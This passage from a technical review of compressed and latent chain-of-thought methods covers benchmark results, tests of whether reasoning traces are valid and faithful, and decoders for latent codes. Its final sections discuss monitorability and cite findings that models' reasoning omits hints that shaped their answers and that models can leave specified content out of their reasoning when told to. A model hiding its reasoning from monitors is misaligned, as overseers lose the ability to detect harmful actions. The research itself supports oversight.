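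In *ImgCoT*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closest to a fair comparison. Their method draws the reasoning steps as a diagram of boxes and arrows, then compresses the picture into eight codes. For comparison, they built a version that compresses the text itself, as Token Assorted does. A looser third version adds the written steps that are hardest for the language model to predict.

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) uses no autoencoder. It adds 64 new tokens, or codes, that have no meaning at first. During training, the codes have access to the written reasoning but the answer doesn't, so anything useful in the reasoning can reach the answer only through the codes. The model then learns to write codes from the question alone, and finally reinforcement learning rewards code sequences that lead to good answers.

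*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses a length penalty and keeps the trace in words. It reports scores for a small model, DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on six tests of mathematics, science and programming. The table compares each shortened version with the closest version that has no compression or length penalty.

| Model and method | Test | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, shortened | Tokens |
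|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, codes from text (Chen and colleagues) | GSM8K | 60.5% | 49.3% | 106 → 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, codes from pictures | GSM8K | 60.5% | 56.8% | 106 → 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, picture codes and some text | GSM8K | 60.5% | 61.0% | 106 → 63 |
| Qwen3-8B, learned codes (Ramji and colleagues) | MATH-500 | 92.6% | 90.8% | 1,671 → 144 |
| Qwen3-8B, learned codes | GPQA-Diamond | 51.5% | 50.5% | 1,382 → 174 |
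| Qwen3-8B, learned codes | AIME 2025 | 25.6% | 24.4% | 9,343 → 3,438 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, stepwise penalty | Six tests | 45.7% | 46.5% | 6,613 → 4,367 |

(MATH-500 is a 500-question sample of MATH, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. The token counts for Qwen3-8B include the answer.)

The 11-point loss with text codes does not refute Token Assorted. Chen and colleagues compressed the whole trace into eight codes, and Token Assorted's own accuracy also collapsed when codes replaced all the text. The version that keeps some text is closer to Token Assorted's method, and it maintained its accuracy with 40% fewer tokens. These results fit the view that codes can safely replace only part of a trace.

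Chen and colleagues also ran a control that Token Assorted lacks, in which they removed the codes from the mixed version and kept the selected text. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.8% on GSM8K and from 10.1% to 9.1% on MATH. The codes seem to contribute something, but most of the accuracy remains when they are removed, and differences this small are hard to judge without margins of error.

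Ramji and colleagues report the most impressive compression, and their result needs the most careful reading. On MATH-500, the codes cut the output by a factor of 11.6 and cost 1.8 points, which is nine questions. How good this is depends on how much the reasoning was worth in the first place. One way to express it is the share of the trace's benefit that survives:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{short}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

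where each $A$ is an accuracy. The same Qwen model, fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, scored 85.8%. The full trace was therefore worth 6.8 points and the codes 5.0, which makes $R$ about 74%. Even this figure is approximate, because the model without reasoning had no reinforcement learning. A benchmark on which a model does well without a trace can't reveal much damage from shortening it.

AIME 2025, a 30-question competition, is the hardest test and calls for more reasoning. The codes lowered accuracy there by 1.2 points, about a third of one question. But the model can write at most 128 codes, and its output averaged 3,438 tokens, so on average more than 3,300 tokens were ordinary text written after the codes ended.

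The baseline is also limited. Ramji and colleagues switched off Qwen3-8B's built-in thinking mode and trained the written reasoning separately, so the result does not show that codes can match the model's own long traces. The compression also required substantial training, with three rounds of preparation on 600,000 examples and a million attempts of reinforcement learning on up to 32 high-end processors.

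Gains from reinforcement learning can also be mistaken for gains from brevity. The DeepSeek model scored 42.3% before any such training. After training with the stepwise penalty, its accuracy was 4.2 points higher and its output less than half as long. Training with the same rewards but no length penalty brought the model to 45.7%, so the penalty itself accounts for only 0.8 points of the gain and a 34% cut in tokens. That is still a good result, since the shorter traces did not reduce average accuracy.

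Some papers compare a new code only with older codes. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, report up to 20-fold compression and better accuracy than earlier methods that reason without words. They call their framework the first to reason in discrete codes, although Token Assorted used such codes in 2025. The earlier methods are weak baselines. With Qwen3-4B on grade-school problems, one of them, CoLaR, scored 40.0%, while written reasoning scored 83.1%.

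Baseline scores also vary widely between papers. Chang and colleagues list iCoT, which gradually deletes the written steps during training, at 13.5% on those grade-school problems, a figure they took from earlier work and far below the score for written reasoning. When Ramji and colleagues ran iCoT themselves on MATH-500, it scored 88.6%, within about a point of a model fine-tuned on written reasoning. The models, tests and training data differ, but a gap this large is a reason to distrust any method's score in a rival's table, so an independent rerun of Token Assorted would be valuable.

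### Fast and slow modes in current models

Dualformer's user picks a mode by supplying the first token of the response, either "plan" for an immediate answer or "create" for a trace. Some current language models have similar controls. Qwen models have a setting that turns thinking on or off, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lets users choose a level of effort. These similarities aren't evidence that either design came from Dualformer.

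*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) measured the effect of Qwen's thinking switch on a four-billion-parameter model without changing its weights. With thinking on, the model scored 77.1% and used an average of 8,728 tokens. With thinking off, it scored 53.0% and used 1,943. Thinking used an average of about 281 extra tokens for each percentage point gained.

With thinking off, the model's responses still average 1,943 tokens, so unlike Dualformer in fast mode, it can work through a problem before answering. Thinking mode also uses 4.5 times as many tokens. A fairer test would compare one answer with thinking on to four or five with it off, using a vote or a checker to choose among them.

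The Dualformer paper's comparison with commercial reasoning models is now of historical interest only. In 2024, Su and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini a 30×30 maze as a list of wall coordinates, with two solved 10×10 mazes as examples. Both models proposed breadth-first search, a standard way to find shortest paths, but returned paths that ran through walls. The answer from o1-preview included the assumption that no walls were in the way. One maze is not enough to measure a model's ability, and the result doesn't show how the systems of late 2026 would perform. A model that can run code can write a search program and solve such a maze exactly.

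Specialised networks have been tested more systematically on mazes of this size. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small recurrent network that writes no trace, finds the shortest path in 74.5% of its 30×30 test mazes. This figure isn't comparable with the 97.6% for Dualformer's slow mode, because Dualformer had 64 attempts at each maze and learned from 100,000 mazes. The recurrent model learned from only 1,000, and its test contains only mazes with long routes.

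## Checking whether a visible trace is valid and affects the answer

The accuracy scores for Searchformer and Dualformer depend almost entirely on the plan. Su and colleagues evaluated each response "regardless of the generated trace part". Lehnert and colleagues did the same except in their exact-match test. Most of the scores therefore don't show whether a trace correctly records a search, or whether the model used it to find the plan.

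### Legible, valid and faithful

A trace is legible if a person or a checking program can read it without further decoding. It is valid if its steps obey the rules of the algorithm it is supposed to record. It is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer, or, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) puts it, if it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on.

These properties can come apart even in the 3×3 maze from earlier, with its start at 0 2, its goal at 1 0 and walls at 1 2 and 2 0:

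- **Legible but invalid.** The clause `create 1 2 c1 c2` clearly adds a cell to the frontier, but that cell is a wall. A latent code in the same place would not even be legible.
- **Valid but unfaithful.** The nine-clause trace for this maze reaches the goal through 0 0. Suppose a model writes that trace and then a plan through 1 1. The plan is just as short, but the model can't have got it by reading the recorded route backwards.
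- **Faithful but invalid.** If a model adds the wall cell 1 2 to the frontier and then plans a path through the wall, the trace may show exactly where it went wrong.

A program can test legibility and validity from the text alone. Faithfulness concerns what happens inside the network, so testing it usually means changing the trace and checking whether the plan changes.

### Replaying a trace against the rules of A*

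A checking program starts with an empty frontier and an empty closed set and processes the clauses in order. For a "create" clause, it checks that the cell is open and next to the most recently closed cell, that the cost so far is one higher than that cell's, and that the estimate equals the Manhattan distance. For a "close" clause, it checks that the cell is in the frontier and that no other frontier cell has a lower sum of cost and estimate. At the end, it checks that the goal is in the closed set and that the route back from it matches the plan. Unlike the exact-match test, the program accepts any legal way of breaking ties.

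Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built such a program for *Beyond Semantics*, the main outside test of traces in Searchformer's format. They released a first version of the paper in May 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it with new experiments in 2026.

Their program records only the first error in each trace, because one wrong step can make many later ones look wrong. The first version's list of errors includes closing a cell while another has a lower sum. The published appendix omits that error and adds a mismatch between trace and plan. Neither list includes a wrong cost or a missing neighbour. A checker limited to these errors would accept the 3×3 trace without `create 1 1 c2 c1`, although A* always records that cell. So it could miss the kind of omission a model might learn when retrained on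 its shortest answers.

### What remains checkable after Dualformer's deletions

For each example that Dualformer trains on, a program either keeps the trace complete or cuts it at one of four levels, choosing at random. Each level deletes more than the one before, and each deletion takes something away from the checker. In the 3×3 maze the levels work out as follows:

| Level | Trace tokens left | What a program can still check |
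|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 45 | Every step, including the order of exploration |
| 1: no "close" clauses | 25 | Whether each cell is open and borders an earlier one, and whether its costs are right |
| 2: no costs either | 15 | Whether each cell is open and borders an earlier one |
| 3: about 30% of the remaining clauses gone | 9 or 12 | Whether each listed cell is open |
| 4: no trace | 0 | Only the plan |

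At level 1, a program can still infer part of the missing order. For example, the clause `create 0 0 c2 c1` can only follow from exploring 0 1. But when A* explores a dead end and finds no new cell, only a "close" clause records that step, so removing the "close" clauses leaves no record of it.

If the costs are removed from the trace, a program can still recompute them from the coordinates, but it can no longer check whether the model got them right.

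Level 3 causes a worse problem because a checker can't distinguish a dropped clause from an illegal move. If `create 0 1` is missing, for example, the list jumps two cells, from 0 2 to 0 0. Traces at levels 2 and 3 look alike, and Dualformer learns from both, so a gap in either kind doesn't prove that a move was illegal. For mazes, the training program kept 45% of traces complete, used levels 1 to 3 for a sixth each and dropped the whole trace in 5%. If slow mode reproduces this mix, about 47% of its traces are complete and 35% are bare lists of cells in which gaps are ambiguous.

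A* always returns a shortest path, so a complete trace that passes every check, including the one for missing neighbours, proves that its route is a shortest one. The proof holds even if the trace is unfaithful and the network found the plan in some other way. In fast mode, a program can still check that the path avoids walls, but it has to run its own search to find out whether a shorter path exists.

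### How often correct plans follow invalid traces

*Beyond Semantics* trains models of about 380 million parameters from random weights, using the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with the vocabulary cut to 944 tokens. The published version includes models trained on 500,000 mazes of 30×30 cells, made with Searchformer's method of scattering walls at random. It tests them on 1,000 mazes from each of five generators. Besides Searchformer's method, these are Wilson's, Kruskal's and the depth-first generator, which produce mazes without loops, and the "drunkard's walk", which carves out caves. A plan counts as correct if it reaches the goal legally, even if it is not the shortest.

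The table compares a model trained on correct traces with one trained on swapped traces, each taken from a different maze.

| Test mazes | Correct traces: plan correct | Share of those plans with a valid trace | Swapped traces: plan correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchformer's generator | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% |
| Drunkard's walk | 62.1% | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| Wilson | 40.8% | 89.0% | 45.8% |
| Kruskal | 44.6% | 93.0% | 51.0% |
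| Depth-first | 19.9% | 85.4% | 29.0% |

When the training traces were correct, 7% to 19% of the correct plans still followed an invalid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace's validity does not reliably predict whether the plan is correct.

Their own figures suggest that a trace's validity predicts the plan's correctness rather well. Across the five test sets combined, 39.7% of the responses contained no error. Together with the table, this means that about 97% of the error-free traces led to a correct plan, against about 10% of the others. The 97% is inflated because the program counts a mismatch between trace and plan as an error. If those mismatches were all valid traces followed by wrong plans, it would fall to 83%, still leaving a large gap. The gap doesn't prove that valid traces cause correct plans, since a difficult maze could lead to errors in both.

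About half of the faulty responses had a trace that the program couldn't parse. In another 18% of all responses, the model closed a cell that was not in the frontier. In 6.7%, the search was legal but the plan didn't match it, which is the study's most direct evidence of unfaithful traces.

For a second training run, the table lists much lower validity, between 18.7% and 62.3%. These percentages may be the share of all answers that had both a correct plan and a valid trace, since each is just below the model's plan accuracy on the same mazes. If so, 91% to 98% of the correct plans had valid traces, more than in the first run.

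Trace validity falls sharply on unfamiliar types of maze. In the first version, a model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes wrote valid traces for 95.2% of its correct plans on new Wilson mazes. On caves, it found 25 correct plans in 1,000 attempts, and one had a valid trace. The team also checked Searchformer's own maze models, which have 15 to 175 million parameters, and found a significant number of correct plans with invalid traces at every size.

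### Training on traces from the wrong mazes

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. It learned to write a well-formed search of some other maze, followed by a plan for the maze in the prompt. On all five test sets, it still did better than the model trained on correct traces. The team got the same result when they repeated the training from different starting weights and when they shuffled the traces differently.

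The first version also included a solution-only model, which solved 35.1% of Wilson mazes, compared with 50.1% for the model with correct traces and 51.6% for the one with swapped traces. A trace can evidently help without describing the problem being solved. The extra tokens may just let the network do more computation, as pause tokens do. The team suggests that the trace tokens act as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can read them.

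The experiment doesn't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores them. A model trained on swapped traces has to learn to disregard what it writes, but one trained on correct traces can learn to take its plan from the search, so mistakes in the search would spoil the plan. This dependence would explain why the model trained on correct traces did worse and so rarely recovered from a faulty trace, while the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1% of Searchformer-style mazes after traces that were always wrong.

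The Arizona model may also have needed more training. It was trained for 250,000 steps, or two million examples at the first version's batch size of eight mazes. Searchformer's maze models were trained on 6.4 million examples, and the largest, less than half the size of the Arizona model, passed the exact-match test on 70.2% of 30×30 mazes. The two setups differ in other ways, but learning to imitate A* probably takes longer than learning to ignore noise.

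The published version also includes a test on a pretrained language model, Qwen3-8B, with the A* steps written out in English. The team fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes:

| Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Depth-first | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard's walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
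| Searchformer's generator | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

Valmeekam and colleagues see this as preliminary support for their earlier findings, because the model trained on swapped traces does far better than the original Qwen model, which solved 1.3% of the Wilson mazes. But fine-tuning without any trace produces a similar improvement. Compared with that, swapped traces lowered accuracy slightly on three test sets and by 23 points on caves. On depth-first mazes, accuracy was 23 points higher with correct traces than with swapped ones. For the larger model, the content of the trace mattered and irrelevant traces had no clear benefit.

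Further training with rewards for correct plans did not reliably make traces more valid. After this training, a model trained with three quarters of its traces swapped solved 91.2% of Wilson mazes, up from 60.0%, but the share of its correct plans with valid traces fell from 30.3% to 13.2%. With a quarter swapped, both figures rose. Searchformer's bootstrapping also selects answers by their plans and lengths, so it could raise or lower validity.

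### The same test on school mathematics

Vardhan Palod and Kambhampati worked on both *Beyond Semantics* and a follow-up with different results, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026). The follow-up used iGSM, a generator of word problems about invented quantities, such as the number of organs per salt marsh. iGSM records which other quantities each quantity depends on, so a program can check every step of a solution. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts.

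The team trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. In some training sets they shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace. The table shows the share of correct answers by number of operations.

| Training traces | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
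| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped with another problem's | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Swapped traces were nearly useless on these problems, since a model that always answered zero would score about 15%. They were no better than writing no trace. Shuffling the first 10% of sentences did no harm, although it scrambled about a fifth of the tokens and made every trace invalid. A trace can therefore contain a lot of nonsense and still be useful, but it has to include material from the right problem.

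Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those on mazes because the unfamiliar mazes change the layout within a grid of fixed size, while harder iGSM problems require more steps that depend on one another. A network can do only a limited number of these steps without writing down intermediate results. The swapped-trace model's results fit this explanation, since it answered nearly every problem with up to four operations and failed only as the chains grew longer.

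Even the model trained on correct traces often wrote invalid ones on hard problems. Invalid traces accompanied 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, slightly more than half of these invalid traces looked sound on their own and failed only when the program compared them with the problem.

Many of those answers were correct by chance. In 234 of the 750 cases, a step used the wrong quantity but still gave the right value, and in another 119 the model later multiplied a wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are common with only 23 possible values, so the rate might be lower in ordinary arithmetic. Puduppully and colleagues also state that their experiments don't measure whether a trace is faithful.

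### Changing the trace to see whether the answer changes

A direct test of faithfulness keeps the trained model as it is and alters its trace. One common version cuts the trace short. *LIFT* (2025) gives the formula for the effect of removing step $i$ and everything after it, based on a method by Tamera Lanham and colleagues:

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1,\dots,r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

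Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer and $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the steps of the trace. Suppose a model gives its plan a probability of 0.9 after the full trace and 0.3 when the last four clauses are missing. The score is $\log(0.9/0.3)$, or about 1.1. A score near zero would mean those clauses had almost no effect on the plan's probability.

A high score would be hard to interpret for Searchformer. The model was never trained on plans that follow an unfinished search, so cutting the trace might disrupt its planning even if it doesn't use the missing steps. Dualformer would be a better subject because it was trained to plan from incomplete traces.

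The 3×3 maze allows a cleaner test because cells 0 0 and 1 1 tie, and a shortest path runs through each. A researcher could replace the end of the trace with an equally valid search that explores 1 1 instead of 0 0, then let the model write the plan. If the model derives its plan from the trace, the plan should run through 1 1. If it still runs through 0 0, the plan probably came from somewhere else. The Searchformer and Dualformer evaluations include no such test.

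*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports similar tests on large language models. The researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, using 50 questions and 100 samples per model in each condition. As the title indicates, the hints influenced the answers, but the models didn't acknowledge them. This is evidence that traces can affect answers in large models, and that a model's account of its own reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer.

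A 2025 study of open reasoning models by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). A trace can therefore be partly faithful, with some steps that contribute to the answer and others that could be removed.

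### What this means for shortening traces

Kambhampati's group takes the most sceptical view, arguing in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) against treating such text as thoughts at all. *State over Tokens* (2025) takes a milder view: the tokens store the state of a computation between passes through the network, and their meaning in English may be misleading. Both views are consistent with the results from the swapped mazes and the shuffled mathematics.

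This evidence calls for caution mainly because most of it comes from small networks trained from scratch on synthetic problems. The advantage of swapped traces disappeared in Qwen3-8B. Quanta Magazine reports that every researcher it interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed an earlier critique by Apple researchers as the result of a training quirk in obsolete models. Outsiders can't easily check whether the findings apply to the newest systems without access to their raw traces.

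If visible traces are not faithful, readers lose less than it seems when traces are deleted, because they lose a plausible story rather than a record of how the model reached its answer. Dualformer learned from many incomplete traces, yet its optimal-of-64 rate on 30×30 mazes was higher than the complete-trace model's, at 97.6% against 93.3%. This fits the view that little is lost, but it is weak evidence about whether a trace's content matters. *Beyond Semantics* cites Dualformer's results as support on the grounds that a trace with missing steps is no longer a real run of A*. However, a shortened trace still comes from a search of the right maze, and leaving out true steps is a much milder change than substituting a search of another maze.

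If the traces are faithful, each deletion removes evidence, and how much depends on what is deleted. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that removing everything except numbers and symbols from written calculations had little effect on accuracy. The reader loses the explanations but can still check the intermediate results. Replacing those results with latent tokens also worked on multiplication problems, but then the reader can no longer check them.

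Shorter traces can also be harder to learn from. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) compared training on efficient and inefficient traces for shortest-path problems, all of them correct. Only the model trained on the inefficient traces, which were about 75% longer, generalised reliably to new graphs. The difference may be due to the content of the traces or to the extra tokens.

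A short trace also doesn't prove that the model has worked out which steps matter. In experiments by Puduppully and colleagues, the models' conciseness matched that of their training data. On 15-operation problems, 99.9% of traces were free of unnecessary steps after training on minimal solutions, compared with only 40% after training on solutions that computed every quantity in the problem.

The parts of a trace that help a checker may not help the model. The "close" clauses and costs let a program verify the order of an A* search, but Dualformer found optimal plans more often after training on many traces without them. Someone who needs to audit the search would still have reason to keep those clauses, even if they don't improve accuracy.

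## Recovering what latent codes hide

A Dualformer trace with missing pieces still consists of keywords and coordinates, so a program can parse what remains. A latent code is only a number, and Su and colleagues rely on their decoder to address the safety concerns that opaque codes may raise.

The Token Assorted preprint doesn't report how accurately its decoder turns codes back into text. It includes several answers that begin with codes, but not the text those codes decode to. Some arithmetic gives an upper limit on how much the decoder could recover.

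### What fits in ten bits

A choice among $K$ codes carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits. If each code replaces $r$ text tokens, the capacity per token is

$$\frac{\log_2 K}{r}$$

For mathematics, $K$ is 1,024 and $r$ is 16, which gives 10/16, or 0.625 bits per token. The logic codebook has 64 entries and a capacity of 0.375 bits per token. These are upper limits, because codes that occur unevenly carry less information. An autoencoder that used only 200 of its codes, each equally often, would convey 7.6 bits per chunk instead of 10. Su and colleagues don't report how often each code occurs.

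A three-digit number can take 900 values, so a code that specified one exactly would have almost no capacity left to represent what the number counts or what happens to it next.

The exact wording can therefore come back only when it is easy to guess. A decoder that already knows the problem needs the code just for the parts it can't predict. For ten bits to be enough, the 16 tokens $c_1,\dots,c_{16}$ of a chunk must satisfy roughly

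$$-\sum_{j=1}^{16}\log_2 p\left(c_j \mid \text{prompt, earlier text}\right) \le 10$$

This requires a geometric mean probability of at least 65% per token. Given the question about Mark's bike, an opening such as "To find out how many days Mark needs to save" might meet this threshold. A chunk from the middle of a competition problem, where the solver chooses a method, probably wouldn't. The actual decoder also predicts less well than an ideal one because it has only two layers and receives the prompt as a single vector and the earlier text as codes.

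Using two text tokens per code raises the capacity limit to five bits per token, but it eliminates most of the reduction in length.

The ten-bit limit applies to the code but not to the computation at its position. Processing a code produces internal vectors that the network can use when computing later tokens, as it can with pause tokens. A decoder that receives only the code's number has no access to these vectors.

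### Words that come from the prompt

One printed answer shows how hard it would be to judge the decoder by eye. Asked for "15 choose 2", the number of ways to pick two items from 15, the model begins with the codes 888, 744, 196, 92 and 557, which stand for up to 80 tokens of text and carry at most 50 bits. It then continues in ordinary notation with an equals sign, writes out the factorials, cancels the common factors and correctly gets 105.

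The hidden text presumably introduced the formula. Anyone could write a plausible version of that text from the question and the visible continuation, without looking at the codes. The decoder has a similar advantage because it receives a summary of the prompt. If it produced a fluent sentence about choosing two items from 15, every word might have come from the prompt rather than the codes.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) states that a trace can't help anyone monitor the model if it carries no information beyond the prompt. The paper distinguishes this failure from poor legibility, where the information is present but hard to understand, and from mistakes by the monitor. Latent codes are vulnerable to all three, because a code may lack the information, a person can't read it unaided, and the decoder may turn it into the wrong words.

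The decoder also learned only from codes made from existing text, whereas the language model generates codes that were not made from any text. The model learned by imitation which codes tend to follow which problems, so its codes probably keep roughly the same meanings. But its training never compares the codes it generates with the text the decoder produces from them. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could change how the model uses the codes, making the decoded text less accurate.

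### Experiments that would test the decoder

The easiest experiment uses worked solutions that the autoencoder has never seen. A researcher encodes each solution, decodes it, and counts how many tokens come back correctly, scoring numbers and operations separately from names and phrasing. The same decoder also needs a run with the prompt and one fixed, meaningless code in every position. If $a_{\text{codes}}$ and $a_{\text{prompt}}$ are the two accuracies, the codes' contribution is

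$$G = \frac{a_{\text{codes}} - a_{\text{prompt}}}{1 - a_{\text{prompt}}}$$

Suppose the decoder gets 79% of the tokens right with the real codes and 70% with the prompt alone. $G$ is then only 30%, despite the high accuracy, because the codes supplied 9 of the 30 percentage points that the prompt left open. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of this form to measure how much a written trace helps an observer predict a model's answers.

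Codes that the language model wrote itself need another method, since there is no original text to compare with the decoded text. A researcher could replace the codes in an answer with the decoded text and calculate the probability the model assigns to the rest of the answer. If the decoder has captured what the codes contributed, this probability should barely change. The researcher could then repeat the calculation with the codes deleted and nothing in their place. If the probability still barely changes, the codes didn't matter in that answer, and the test can't tell a good decoder from a bad one.

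The researcher can test where the decoded words come from by pairing the codes with the wrong prompt, for example by giving the decoder the five codes from "15 choose 2" with the question about Mark's bike. If the output is about days and dollars and mentions no formula, the prompt supplied the content. If the output applies a counting formula to Mark's savings, the codes carry the method, which is about all that ten bits per chunk can hold, and the prompt supplies the details.

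A swap test would show whether the model uses the codes in a way that matches their decoded text. In the bike problem, the model wrote code 123 and reached the correct answer, 25 days. The researcher would find codes that decode to adding Mark's $50 to the price, insert them in place of code 123, and have the model regenerate the rest. An answer of 35 days would fit the new codes. The test also needs controls, because a changed answer might only mean that the swap disrupted the model's reasoning. Codes that decode to a paraphrase of the original should leave the answer at 25, and randomly chosen codes would show how often an arbitrary swap changes it.

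A researcher could run a simpler check without the decoder by listing the training chunks behind a code, such as code 888. The 395,000 training examples average four or five codes each, so they contain about 1.8 million encoded chunks, or some 1,800 per code if the codes are equally common. If nearly all the chunks behind code 888 introduce a formula, the code has a meaning that people can look up. If they have little in common, any single sentence the decoder gives for the code is only one of many possible guesses.

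### Decoding in other latent methods

No published study appears to have run the wrong-prompt or swap test on discrete codes. The nearest evidence comes from Chang and colleagues, who pair discrete codes with an auxiliary decoder. In their case studies, the decoder returned readable steps with the right mathematical logic, but it sometimes wrote "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters". They regard these errors as inconsequential.

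A decoder that could copy names from the question would probably have got Eliza right, so the mathematical logic may well have come from the codes. The substitutions also show that the decoder fills gaps with likely words without indicating that it is guessing. A wrong name is harmless in a school problem, but it would matter if the reader wanted to know whose account a model was about to change. A few well-chosen examples don't establish how often the decoder gets a number or an operation wrong.

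Published reconstruction scores also need careful reading. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) compresses segments of reasoning into vectors, which can hold far more information than a ten-bit code, and reports a reconstruction accuracy of 0.9363. If that figure counts tokens and the errors are independent, the method would reconstruct a 16-token passage without error only about 35% of the time. In *LaDiR* (2025), the decoder reconstructs each word from the latent vectors and the original text before it, so high accuracy would partly reflect how well a language model continues a sentence.

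*CoLT* (2026) avoids the problem by design. The language model produces a few latent tokens for a reasoning step, a decoder turns them into text, and the text replaces them in the context. The model continues from the same words that a person reads, so a decoding mistake becomes part of the reasoning and can be caught there. The model is trained on school problems whose solutions divide neatly into equations. According to the paper, longer steps may exceed what the latent tokens can hold.

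Other researchers have had some success in reading continuous vectors, the kind Coconut uses. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examines whether models need their latent tokens at all, then tries to read the tokens by converting each one into probabilities for ordinary words. The words often matched the steps of the correct solution. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also alters the vectors. It trains probes, small programs that look for particular information in a network's internal state, and shifts the vectors along the directions they find. This improved the model's reasoning without further training, which is some evidence that the readable content of the vectors affects the answers. Both approaches could serve as a model for the swap test on Token Assorted.

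### What monitoring stands to lose

A mathematics student loses very little if the first line of a solution is unreadable. The loss could be larger when a model acts on its own, for example by running code or handling accounts, and someone has to notice if it starts doing something harmful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is often another language model that reads the system's actions, its written reasoning or both.

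In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue for reading models' reasoning. The roughly 40 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. As *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises their argument, models that reason in natural language may reveal an intention to misbehave before they act on it, but new training methods or a move to latent reasoning could remove this early warning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* adds that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

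The argument is strongest for hard tasks, because a plan that needs more steps than a transformer's layers can carry out in one pass should leave some written record. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that have to write out serial reasoning, all else being equal, until researchers have equally good ways of looking inside the network.

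Latent codes weaken the property because they let the model take extra steps without words. The size of this effect depends on the number of codes. In Token Assorted's mathematics data, a trace contains at most 16 codes, which together carry at most 160 bits, as much as 20 ASCII characters, and any remaining steps stay in words. On the logic tests, codes usually replaced the whole trace, so a monitor would usually have had only codes to read.

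Discrete codes leave less room for hidden reasoning than continuous vectors. Each internal vector in GPT-2 has 768 numbers, or more than 12,000 bits at 16 bits per number. When Coconut feeds such a vector back into the model, it can in principle pass on over a thousand times as much information as a code from Token Assorted. A monitor can also log codes, count them and compare them across answers, which is much harder with vectors that never repeat exactly.

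Visible reasoning has become a less complete record even in models that use no latent codes. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties AISI tracks in its tests of new models are weakening, some faster than it had expected. Models can solve harder problems without writing out their working, and are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI has learned mental arithmetic and can also dodge monitoring?"), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

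*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) traces part of the change to ordinary progress in training. Models that predict text better after pretraining can also do more without written steps, and some architectural changes have the same effect. The team describes its measurements as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) calls on all the leading laboratories to publish this relationship for their own models.

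These findings apply to the text that Token Assorted leaves in place as well as to the codes. A model that can do more reasoning internally has less need to write the important steps in that text.

### Whether shorter reasoning is harder to monitor

Shortening a trace but keeping it in words is a milder change than replacing it with codes. Lewis-Lim and colleagues studied its effects directly, using reinforcement learning on 2,223 competition problems to train three open models of four to eight billion parameters to reason more briefly. They tried three methods. ThinkPrune cuts off every answer at a fixed length, L1 puts a target length in the prompt, and GLP rewards a correct answer for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

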